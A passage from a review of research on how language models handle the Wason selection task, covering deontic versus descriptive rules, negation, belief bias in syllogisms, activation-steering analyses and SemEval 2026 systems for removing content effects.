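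The elementary-school rule shows that the social category is loosely defined as well. It concerns people, but going to elementary school at 27 is neither a benefit nor an obvious burden, so nobody gains by breaking the rule. Abe and colleagues object that Seals and Shalin give no explicit criterion for calling a rule social. The models still did better on the social rules than on the non-social ones, perhaps because the social rules involve obligations or people, or just because they use a kind of sentence that these models handle better.

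### Larger and newer models

Seals and Shalin tested nine more models, seven of them larger than the original four, and report that the overall pattern of results was similar. Their own figures don't support this very well. The table gives DC-PMI scores in the original presentation for the twelve models that have a score for both kinds of rule:

| Model | Parameters | Arbitrary | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
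| BLOOM | 7 billion | 13% | 29% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 13% | 29% |
| MPT | 7 billion | 20% | 26% |
| Guanaco | 7 billion | 16% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 20% | 16% |
| WizardLM | 7 billion | 14% | 19% |
| Guanaco | 13 billion | 23% | 19% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 24% | 21% |
| WizardLM | 13 billion | 17% | 15% |
| MPT | 30 billion | 20% | 17% |
| WizardLM | 30 billion | 11% | 14% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 17% | 16% |

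All four of the original models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, but only two of the other eight did. Those eight averaged 18% on arbitrary rules and 17% on realistic ones, which is what random guessing would produce. Falcon and MPT did better on realistic rules only in their smaller versions.

The realistic scores combine social and non-social rules, so they could hide a social advantage if a model did worse on non-social rules, as the odds ratios suggest the original four did. Still, these figures give no evidence that the finding extends to the other models.

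The scoring method matters too. With raw probabilities, none of the original four models scored above 16% on any kind of rule in the original presentation. Seals and Shalin describe the pattern as similar to the DC-PMI results, but a difference between two scores at or below chance is hard to interpret.

Nobody appears to have repeated the design with larger or newer models. Abe and colleagues come closest. They test more capable models on the selection task, but they compare deontic rules with arbitrary descriptive ones, so familiarity and social form change together. They also note that Seals and Shalin used early and relatively small models.

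The PaLM 2 models did well on Lampinen and colleagues' recombined rules without needing a familiar pairing, which provides part of the missing evidence. But those rules have no matching non-social set, so the results cannot show that the social form was the reason.

In a later experiment with a different task, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) varied the form of a rule independently of the familiarity of its content. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave models short arguments and tested whether the models could recognise which conclusions followed. Some arguments were about obligation and permission, while others were about what is certain or possible. For example, "you must take care of your health" implies that you are allowed to take care of it, just as "it is certain that the climate is changing" implies that it may be changing.

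Each kind of argument appeared with content that agreed with common sense, with content that contradicted it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children"), and with invented words ("it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). There were 1,120 problems with one premise and 960 with two.

Ozeki and colleagues found that whether models did better on arguments about obligation or on the other kind depended on the task, whereas content affected their answers on both. This is roughly the reverse of what Seals and Shalin found, and it suggests that rules about what people must do are not easier for models simply because of their form.

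The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one tests whether a model recognises a valid argument and the other tests which cards it chooses to check. Nor is the comparison between social and non-social rules, since the arguments about certainty can also concern people, such as one concluding that a student who misses orientation must be new. A model judging an argument can also be misled by how believable the conclusion seems. The selection task has no conclusion to judge, so familiar content could matter more in one task than in the other.

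## Rules of obligation, negated rules and models trained to reason

Abe and colleagues sorted rules by whether they oblige or forbid someone to do something, whereas Seals and Shalin sorted them by whether they were social. Abe and colleagues' study, presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, appears to be the only one that has tested reasoning models on newly written selection-task problems.

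### The problems and the scores

The researchers began with 20 deontic rules and 20 descriptive ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the rules from templates, and the researchers corrected them, often heavily. They then added "not" by hand to the antecedent, the consequent or both, which gave four versions of each rule, for 80 deontic and 80 descriptive problems. In the deontic rules, the negated consequent was a prohibition, so "the visitor must enter the room" became "the visitor must not enter the room".

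The researchers tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four were reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss in two sizes and Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes. The other five were ordinary models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered every problem once with no examples and once after two solved examples, one deontic and one descriptive. They chose examples whose answers differed from the correct answer to the problem, so copying would not help. The ordinary models also answered a third time after an instruction to think step by step, which reasoning models do anyway.

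Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on deontic rules, then on descriptive rules. Abe and colleagues publish the first figure and its lead over the second. Subtracting that lead from the first figure gives the second. A random guess is right about 6% of the time.

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 / 40 | 91.2 / 50 | |
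| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100 / 70 | 98.8 / 68.8 | |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5 / 52.5 | 98.8 / 61.3 | |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8 / 60 | 100 / 75 | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 / 12.5 | 21.2 / 8.7 | 38.8 / 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 / 28.7 | 78.7 / 37.5 | 43.8 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 / 38.8 | 76.2 / 47.5 | 62.5 / 37.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 / 52.5 | 78.7 / 62.5 | 83.8 / 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 / 21.2 | 38.8 / 22.5 | 57.5 / 41.2 |

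Deontic rules were easier in all 23 comparisons. The paper's text gives the largest lead as 41.2 points, but its table shows a lead of 45 points for Qwen3 14B with no examples. Some of the small leads could be due to chance, such as that of Gemma 3 4B, which solved 14 deontic problems and 10 descriptive ones. Chance could not explain the large leads, even allowing for each set of 80 problems coming from only 20 rules.

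The reasoning models did better than the ordinary models on both kinds of rule, but the gap between the two kinds was wider for them. With no examples, they averaged 91% on deontic rules and 56% on descriptive ones, while the ordinary models averaged 51% and 31%. Every reasoning model had solved all six published puzzles that Zhou and colleagues used, but those puzzles were famous. On new descriptive puzzles, none of the reasoning models here scored above 75%.

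Telling the ordinary models to think step by step did not close the gap either. Their average rose to 57% on deontic rules and stayed at about 31% on descriptive ones. Llama 3.3 improved by 21 points on deontic rules and lost 7 on descriptive ones. Lampinen and colleagues had found that written-out reasoning could shrink the content effect, but it helped most when the prompt included worked examples of correct reasoning, and here the models had only the instruction.

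### Matching or confirming

Negated rules allowed Abe and colleagues to test whether models' errors come from matching bias or from confirmation bias, as Evans did with people. Given the rule "If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter the room", a solver with confirmation bias would turn over the cards "lamp on" and "staying outside", while one with matching bias would turn over "lamp on" and "entering".

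On the 20 deontic problems of this form, gpt-oss-20b always turned over the card for the first half of the rule. For the second half, it chose the card that obeys the rule 5% of the time and the card that could expose a violation 95% of the time. This is strong evidence against confirmation bias, but it isn't evidence of matching, because "entering" is also the logically correct card.

The evidence for matching comes from comparing this row with the others. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b chose each card for the second half of a deontic rule, with the lamp rule standing for all 20 problems of its form:

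| Form of the rule | Card that obeys the "must" | Card that breaks it | Card the rule names |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter | 45% | 55% | Obeys |
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter | 5% | 95% | Breaks |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must enter | 60% | 40% | Obeys |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must not enter | 10% | 90% | Breaks |

The card that breaks the rule is a correct choice in every row. The model found it at least 90% of the time when it appeared in the rule and about half the time when it did not. People also do better when a rule has a negated consequent.

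Two ordinary models matched even more strongly on deontic rules. Llama 3.3 turned over the useless second-half card in 62.5% of problems when the rule named it and in none when it did not. For OLMo 2 the figures were 85% and 2.5%. Gemma 3 27B gave the textbook human answer on the plain descriptive rules, choosing q in 90% of them and not-q in none, so it solved none of them. But on the plain deontic rules it chose not-q 75% of the time.

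Models overlooked "not" less often in the antecedent of a rule than in the consequent. When the antecedent of a deontic rule was negated, gpt-oss-20b picked the named but irrelevant card only 15% of the time. Small models did worse on descriptive rules, where Gemma 3 4B picked that card 87.5% of the time.

The abstract by Abe and colleagues reports errors like matching bias in language models generally, which is too broad. Three of the four reasoning models made almost no errors on deontic rules, so there are few errors to classify. On descriptive rules, the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, turning over useless cards more often when the rule did not name them. Abe and colleagues note this exception but don't explain it.

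These results also don't rule out confirmation bias in other tasks. The four-card problem shows the solver all the possible evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in models with another of Wason's puzzles, in which the solver has to come up with the evidence. People were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to work out the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers, and someone who proposes only triples that fit their first guess may never discover that the guess is too narrow. In an earlier adaptation that the paper cites, the models found the rule at most 26% of the time.

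### The third card

The appendix to Abe and colleagues' paper lists how often each model chose each card, and it shows that the reasoning models usually failed on descriptive rules by turning over too much. These are the averages of the four reasoning models with no examples:

| Descriptive rule | Antecedent true (needed) | Antecedent false | Consequent true | Consequent false (needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
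| If p, then q | 100% | 25% | 5% | 79% |
| If p, then not q | 100% | 3% | 6% | 81% |
| If not p, then q | 98% | 4% | 33% | 90% |
| If not p, then not q | 98% | 0% | 53% | 90% |

gpt-oss-120b got 24 of the 80 descriptive problems wrong. It always chose the first correct card and missed the second only four times, so at least 20 of its wrong answers contained both correct cards and an extra one.

The prompt did not require exactly two cards, so the model could always choose a third, though the prompt did include an instruction to turn over no more than needed. Unlike the classic puzzle, it also did not specify what kind of thing was on the back of each card. In Abe and colleagues' printed example, the rule is that a spiral always has a primary colour on its opposite side, and the four cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green.

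A careful solver could therefore reason that the triangle card might have a spiral on its back. The side opposite that spiral would be a triangle, which is not a primary colour, so the rule would be broken. On this reading the solver should turn over the spiral, the triangle and the green card. That answer would count as wrong, because the answer key accepts only the spiral and the green card. The triangle is the "antecedent false" card, which the reasoning models added in a quarter of the plain descriptive problems.

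The same reading explains an answer that Abe and colleagues found hard to interpret. Their rule was that a card without a musical note on one side has no word for a feeling on the other, and the cards showed a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The correct choices in the answer key are the percent sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also chose "Fast". The "Fast" side has no musical note, so the card would break the rule if its back read "Sad".

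This explanation fits three of the four patterns. It predicts an extra antecedent-false card for plain rules, no extra card when only the consequent is negated, and an extra consequent-true card when both halves are negated. It only partly fits the pattern for rules with just the antecedent negated, because it predicts that the models would also add the antecedent-false card, and they almost never did. Some of the extra cards may just reflect confusion over negation. Reading "if" as "if and only if" explains the errors less well, because it would lead a solver to add both useless cards on plain rules, and the models seldom added the consequent-true one.

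If the extra cards came from an incomplete prompt, exact-match scoring exaggerates the gap. A more lenient score would count an answer as right if it includes both needed cards, whatever else it includes. The published percentages are enough to work this out, exactly or to within a few points:

| Reasoning model | Exact match, deontic / descriptive | Both needed cards chosen, deontic / descriptive |
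|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 / 40 | 68–70 / 69–73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 / 70 | 100 / 95 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 / 52.5 | 97.5 / 81–83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 / 60 | 98.8 / 90 |

The gap falls from 30 points to 5 for gpt-oss-120b and from 39 to 9 for Qwen3 32B, and disappears for gpt-oss-20b. A lenient score would also reward a model that turned over every card, but the reasoning models were not doing that, since they chose the antecedent-false card in only about 8% of descriptive problems.

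The gap is still real. The deontic problems presumably had the same kind of prompt, and the models almost never added a card to those. One deontic rule is that the guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and its cards read "Sunny", "Rainy", "Guard unlocking the door" and "Guard leaving". Nobody would suppose that "Sunny" is written behind "Rainy", because ordinary knowledge suggests that one side is about the weather and the other is about the guard, even though the prompt doesn't say so. This is an effect of content, but it is different from being better at modus tollens. Adding one sentence about the backs of the cards would show how much of the gap depends on this missing information, and nobody appears to have tried that yet.

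### Obligation and meaning vary together

The main weakness of the design is that the two kinds of rule differ in more than obligation. The descriptive rules all pair unrelated things, while the deontic rules describe situations that make sense and involve people who have something to do.

Two kinds of rule that could separate the effect of obligation from the effect of meaningful content are missing: a descriptive rule with meaningful content, like the claim about travelling to Manchester by car, and an obligation about letters and numbers. Psychologists have long used the second kind, and *Deontic Reasoning and Wason's Selection Task*, Martín and Valiña's review of research up to 2025, describes a standard abstract version of the deontic task. People did much better on Cheng and Holyoak's abstract regulation than on a letter-and-number rule, but no comparable figures for language models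 seem to exist.

The kinds of rule also differ in how much classification they require. To apply the rule that a multiple of 3 has a musical instrument on the opposite side, a model must recognise that 9 is a multiple of 3 and that a bicycle is not an instrument. The card "Sunny" requires less classification because it repeats a word from its rule.

Familiarity with a particular pairing is a less likely explanation, at least for the stronger models. Some of the deontic rules are odd even without a "not", such as one that makes a lawyer's duty to file a document depend on where a car is parked. Negation often makes the rules odder. For example, the rule about nurses and gloves becomes "if blood is spilled, the nurse must not wear gloves", which contradicts what any hospital would require. The researchers negated all 20 of their deontic rules, so many of the 80 problems must state rules that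 no one has ever followed. Yet gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 and Qwen3 32B solved 79, whereas the older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested had dropped to about chance on rules that contradicted ordinary ones. The newer models' success on deontic rules therefore does not come from remembering the specific rule, though it could still come from a general pattern learned from many sentences about what people must do.

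### Whether obligation helps by itself

Ozeki and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Abe's, came closer to isolating the effect of obligation in the study of short arguments described above. Their normative arguments, about what someone must or may do, share logical forms with their epistemic ones, about what is certain or possible. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Microsoft's Phi-4 and two sizes of Llama, none of which is a reasoning model.

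In the published totals for one-premise arguments, Llama 3.3 scored 79% on the normative arguments and 92% on the epistemic ones. This gap may not mean that obligation makes reasoning harder, because the two sets contained different forms. The normative set had eleven and the epistemic set had eight, since three of the normative forms have no epistemic counterpart. Those three are old puzzles in the logic of obligation. One asks whether "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". It does in standard deontic logic, but most people feel that it shouldn't. The expected answer is no, so a model that applied standard deontic logic would be marked wrong.

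On the eight shared forms, the difference mostly disappears:

| Model, no examples | Normative | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-4 | 83.1% | 92.1% |

Only GPT-4o mini did better on the normative arguments, and only by two points. Content mattered more, as the averages of the five models on these shared forms show:

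| Kind of argument | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts common sense | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| Epistemic | 93% | 81% | 89% |

Phi-4 follows the general pattern in Ozeki and colleagues' detailed results. They describe it as an exception that did best on normative arguments that contradict common sense, but the detailed results show the opposite. Two scores seem to be swapped in the summary table.

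Some of the errors on normative arguments came from wording. GPT-4o accepted the step from "must" to "may" only 57% of the time, compared with 92% for the matching step from "certain" to "possible". In one case, GPT-4o rejected the inference that if you must take care of your health, you "can choose to" do so, on the grounds that this phrase makes it optional. The answer key marks this as an error, but many readers would also reject that conclusion.

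The arguments with two premises are closer to the selection task, because some of them use modus tollens, the inference that tells a solver to check the not-q card. Obligation had no steady effect there either. The comparison below covers four of the models, since the printed epistemic scores for Llama 3.3 are identical under all three prompts and look like a misprint:

| Modus tollens with | Normative | Epistemic |
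|---|---|---|
| An "if" rule ("If you are invited to a wedding, you must bring a gift") | 72% | 46% |
| An "all" rule ("All teachers must be qualified") | 58% | 89% |

Obligation raised scores by 26 points with one wording and lowered them by 31 with the other. The models may have understood the English well enough despite the low score for epistemic "if" rules, because the arguments they rejected are open to doubt. Suppose that a student who misses orientation must be new, and that it is not certain that Sam is new. It doesn't obviously follow that Sam attended, because the uncertainty may only mean that no one has checked.

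So obligation itself doesn't reliably help models judge arguments. This weakens the idea that a word like "must" makes conditional reasoning easier for models in general, and makes it more likely that the deontic rules in the selection task were easier because of their content. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the task and the models are different. The models Ozeki and colleagues tested are of the same generation as Llama 3.3, which had the narrowest deontic advantage of the larger ordinary models Abe and colleagues tested.

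### The word "not", and models released since

Newer models still handle negation poorly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions that a model had already answered correctly. For example, the capital of Spain is Madrid, so a question about what is *not* the capital of Spain needs a different answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. The six open models changed theirs in 29% to 63% of cases.

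In the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident of its first answer. If knowing the answer helped to exclude it, the opposite would be expected. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside four of these models. Adding "not" weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour some other city. When the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found something similar in sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models often complete with "bird". The "not" does make "bird" less likely, but parts of the network that link "fly" with "bird" override this effect. Switching some of those parts off largely restored the right preference, and the researchers traced the bias to pre-training, when a model learns from the training corpus.

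This loosely resembles matching bias, since in both cases the model is drawn to what the sentence names despite the "not". But hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a reader might take the "not" for a mistake. The larger reasoning models in the selection task handled "must not" almost perfectly, so trouble with "not" in a quiz question does not necessarily carry over to a rule that someone could break.

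No one seems to have published selection-task results for the strongest models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the deontic advantage persists in them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, include the abstract card question with a vowel and an even number, but they chose their models in 2023, and the newest belong to the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For models that solve nearly every deontic problem, the advantage roughly equals the share of descriptive problems they get wrong. The latest published figure for that share is 25% to 50%, for open reasoning models that had seen two solved examples.

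## Evidence from syllogisms and from inside the models

Much of the recent research on content effects in language models uses syllogisms instead of the selection task. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives two examples with the same form. One concludes that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The other concludes that mice are insects because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen. Neither argument is valid, but the one about roses is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this effect belief bias.

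Evidence about belief bias bears only indirectly on the selection task. Believable content can conflict with logic in a syllogism, as in the argument about roses, whereas abstract content in the selection task merely gives no help, since nobody has beliefs about D and 3 that could favor the wrong card. A model could therefore lose its belief bias completely and still do worse on the letter rule than on the drinking rule.

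### Belief bias in people and models

In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in their own participants and in all five models they also tested on the selection task. The bias came mostly from accepting believable conclusions. When a conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and of three of the models depended more on whether it followed from the premises.

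Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They began with 40 and made three more versions of each by reversing the premises, replacing the meaningful words with invented ones such as "blargs", or doing both. They compared accuracy when logic and belief agree (a valid argument with a believable conclusion, or an invalid one with an unbelievable conclusion) with accuracy when the two conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points.

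The last column of this table, calculated from their published figures as explained below, gives the gap each model would show if belief had no influence on its answers.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 4 |
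| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | 12.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

The expected gaps are nonzero because the two sets of arguments are unbalanced. Poddar and colleagues counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" set are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" set are valid. A model that rejects most arguments will do better on the "agree" set whatever the arguments are about.

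Qwen3-Next Thinking had this habit. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it did so regardless of content, its accuracy would be

agree: (18 × 0.428 + 64 × 0.997) / 82 = 87%

conflict: (58 × 0.428 + 20 × 0.997) / 78 = 57%

These are almost exactly its real scores, so its 28-point gap is weak evidence of belief bias. Across all 14 models, the same calculation accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. The remaining 4 points probably understate the bias, because half of the syllogisms use invented words, which nobody has beliefs about. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B, the actual gap is 10 to 11 points larger than the expected one.

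GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly all the syllogisms correctly, so models that reason at length can evidently avoid belief bias on them. But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee this accuracy. Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected more than half of the valid arguments and gave the same answer to the ordinary and invented-word versions of a syllogism only 82% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-OSS-20B.

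The result for GPT-OSS-20B may also depend on the set-up. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested the model and its larger version on other syllogisms, and dropped both because they scored badly on a measure that combines accuracy with content effect. The bad scores may be partly due to their software, which recorded "invalid" whenever it could not read an answer.

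### Finding "valid" and "plausible" inside a model

Belief bias could arise because a model represents "this follows" and "this is true" in similar ways. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for this similarity in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines.

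When the models had to answer immediately, all ten showed belief bias. These are the accuracies of two of them:

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61% | 93% | 61% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98% | 100% | 97% |

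Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging the gap between the two valid rows and the gap between the two invalid rows. For Qwen2.5-32B, the effect is 35 points with immediate answers and 10 with step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, reasoning reduced it from 21 points to less than 2. Unlike the measure used by Poddar and colleagues, this one doesn't penalise a model just for rejecting most arguments.

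They then examined the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the list for the last token before the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether each syllogism is valid. At each layer, average the activity over all the arguments it called valid, and separately over all those it called invalid.
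2. Subtract the "invalid" average from the "valid" one. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, pointing from "invalid" towards "valid".
3. Ask the model whether each of 1,056 statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", is true, and find the direction from "false" to "true" in the same way. This is the "plausible" direction.
4. Measure how closely the two directions agree.

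The researchers sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, to find out what the model treats as valid.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the directions for "valid" and "plausible" was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues found directions for two unrelated judgements, whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. The similarity of these directions to "valid" was between −0.17 and 0.13. So the overlap between "valid" and "plausible" doesn't arise merely because both tasks ask for one of two answers.

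### Pushing a model along a direction

Two directions can be similar without either affecting the model's answers, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also intervened on the model's activity, a method called activation steering. When the model was about to answer "invalid", they added the "valid" direction to its activity at one layer, and when it was about to answer "valid", they subtracted it. This did almost nothing in the early layers but reversed nearly every answer in some late layers.

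The researchers then swapped the directions, steering the model along "plausible" while it judged validity and along "valid" while it judged truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it reversed about half.

The exchange works because the two directions are similar. The "valid" direction spans the distance from the average "invalid" answer to the average "valid" one. If the "plausible" direction is equally long and the similarity is 0.6, a push along "plausible" also moves the activity 0.6 of the way from "invalid" to "valid". That is past the halfway point and would often be enough to change the answer. The exchange therefore adds little evidence of overlap, but it shows that the model's answers depend on what the two directions share.

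"Valid" and "true" are both ways of agreeing, so their directions may overlap because both carry a general signal for "yes", rather than a sense of what is plausible. The comparison with unrelated judgements doesn't rule this out, because "harmless" and "a broader category" are not clearly ways of saying yes. A better comparison would use a yes-or-no question unrelated to truth or logic, such as whether a sentence contains a particular word.

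Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that models with more overlap tended to have more belief bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each additional 0.1 of overlap was associated with a content effect about 6 points larger. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10 points.

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced belief bias in most of the models, yet the overlap between the directions stayed about the same, so overlap alone can't determine the amount of bias. This may be because belief changes an answer only when the model is nearly undecided. In Qwen2.5-32B, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model answered at once, but after reasoning they formed separate groups further from it. A small push from a believable conclusion would then no longer be enough to change the answer.

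Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas studied how the parts of a model work together on syllogisms. They found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world, according to a summary in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026).

### Attempts to remove the bias

If researchers can locate the activity that causes belief bias, they may be able to cancel it. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity during the truth questions from its average during the validity questions. They then added 1.5 times this difference to one layer while the model judged syllogisms. The content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on what the arguments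 were about.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had more success with a more elaborate method. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". For each of several middle layers, they trained a small network to predict the model's activity on an abstract version from its activity on the meaningful one. To answer a question, the model reads the syllogism twice. The networks make their predictions from the first reading, and the researchers blend these into the model's activity during the second, more strongly towards the end of the text.

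Maraia and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and scored them by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief-bias gap. For example, an accuracy of 80% with a gap of 30 points gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. In English, the average score rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 72.0 and fine-tuning (further training of the model) gave 95.9, though they tested these alternatives on less of the data.

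The small networks were trained only on English, but the method also helped in other languages. In six widely used ones, including French and Chinese, the average rose from 47.8 to 85.6. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it rose only from 52.0 to 68.4.

Processing everything twice takes more computation, and the intervention also makes the models slightly worse at other tasks. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by up to 5% at the best strength and by more than 10% at high strengths. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, more on factual subjects than on formal logic and abstract algebra, as one would expect from a method that suppresses content. Users could switch the intervention off for factual questions, but they would have to know in advance which questions need it.

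The method probably does more than remove content. With it, all six models were 4% to 17% more accurate on meaningful English syllogisms than they were on abstract ones without it. If it only made a model treat "flowers" and "water" like X and Y, the two accuracies should be about the same. The training also used the correct answers, pulling each prediction towards abstract arguments with the same validity and pushing it away from those with the opposite validity. The small networks may therefore have learned to recognise which of the data set's 24 argument forms are valid. That would help a model with syllogisms but not with choosing cards.

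### A competition on content effects

The 2026 edition of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task on removing content effects. Entrants had to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of how plausible they are, in English and in a set of 12 languages. Two of the four subtasks added irrelevant premises, and the systems had to identify the premises the conclusion needed.

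Many entrants did not rely on a model to judge validity. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with the letters A, B and C, then used fixed rules to look up whether the form was valid. This method was correct on every English argument, and on every multilingual one once the model had translated words like "all" and "some" into English. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a similar method and also report a perfect score.

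Kartáč and colleagues did this with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B Thinking. Asked directly, it judged 84% of their 500 practice arguments correctly. Accuracy was 96% when the model only translated the sentences into logical notation and a theorem-proving program gave the verdict, but 79% when the model judged the translated formulas itself. The model could extract the form of an argument fairly well but had trouble working out what followed.

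Other entrants retrained small models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real words with placeholders in the training examples and reached 96.3% accuracy in English. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, generated artificial syllogisms and penalised their models for bias during training. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) combined ordinary language with logical symbols, and its best model scored 27.8 out of 100 on the competition's joint measure of accuracy and content effect.

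SemEval's content effect is hard to interpret, partly because it measures more than the influence of content. Half of it is the gap between accuracy on valid and invalid arguments. Akinfaderin and Diallo had a model translate arguments into logic and a program called Z3 judge them. Translation errors made Z3 reject about half of the valid arguments, whether the conclusions were believable (50.5% correct) or not (53.9%), but it was right on 97% to 98% of the invalid ones. The content effect was therefore 26 points, even though believability made almost no difference.

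Chance also inflates the measure. The English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility, so even an unbiased system will make slightly more errors in some groups than in others. Kartáč and colleagues worked out the average content effect that such a system would show:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

Here a is the system's accuracy and N is the number of arguments in each group. An unbiased system that is 98% accurate should show an effect of about 2.3 points. When Muhamad and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash directly, it was 98.4% accurate with an effect of 2.1 points, so this test shows no sign of bias.

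Kartáč and colleagues simulated many unbiased systems and compared them with the real submissions on the English arguments, where the official ranking had 35 systems. Only four submissions had a content effect that an unbiased system would rarely show by chance. This result doesn't show that ordinary models are free of the bias, because the entrants built their systems to remove it and the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

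### What could carry over to social rules

Bertolazzi and colleagues' work suggests one mechanism that might also make social rules easier. A model may have a general signal for "this makes sense" that responds to both true statements and arguments that seem right. With the drinking rule, this signal could favour checking the 16-year-old, because that is a sensible thing to do in a bar. With the letter rule, no pair of cards would seem more sensible than another, so the model would have to rely on logic alone.

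On the selection task, Lampinen and colleagues' models did little better than chance when a rule contradicted the ordinary one, as we would expect if they relied on a signal for what makes sense. But the PaLM 2 models did well on rules that make little sense, such as the one requiring doctors to have a parachute, and gpt-oss-120b solved every deontic problem, including the odd ones.

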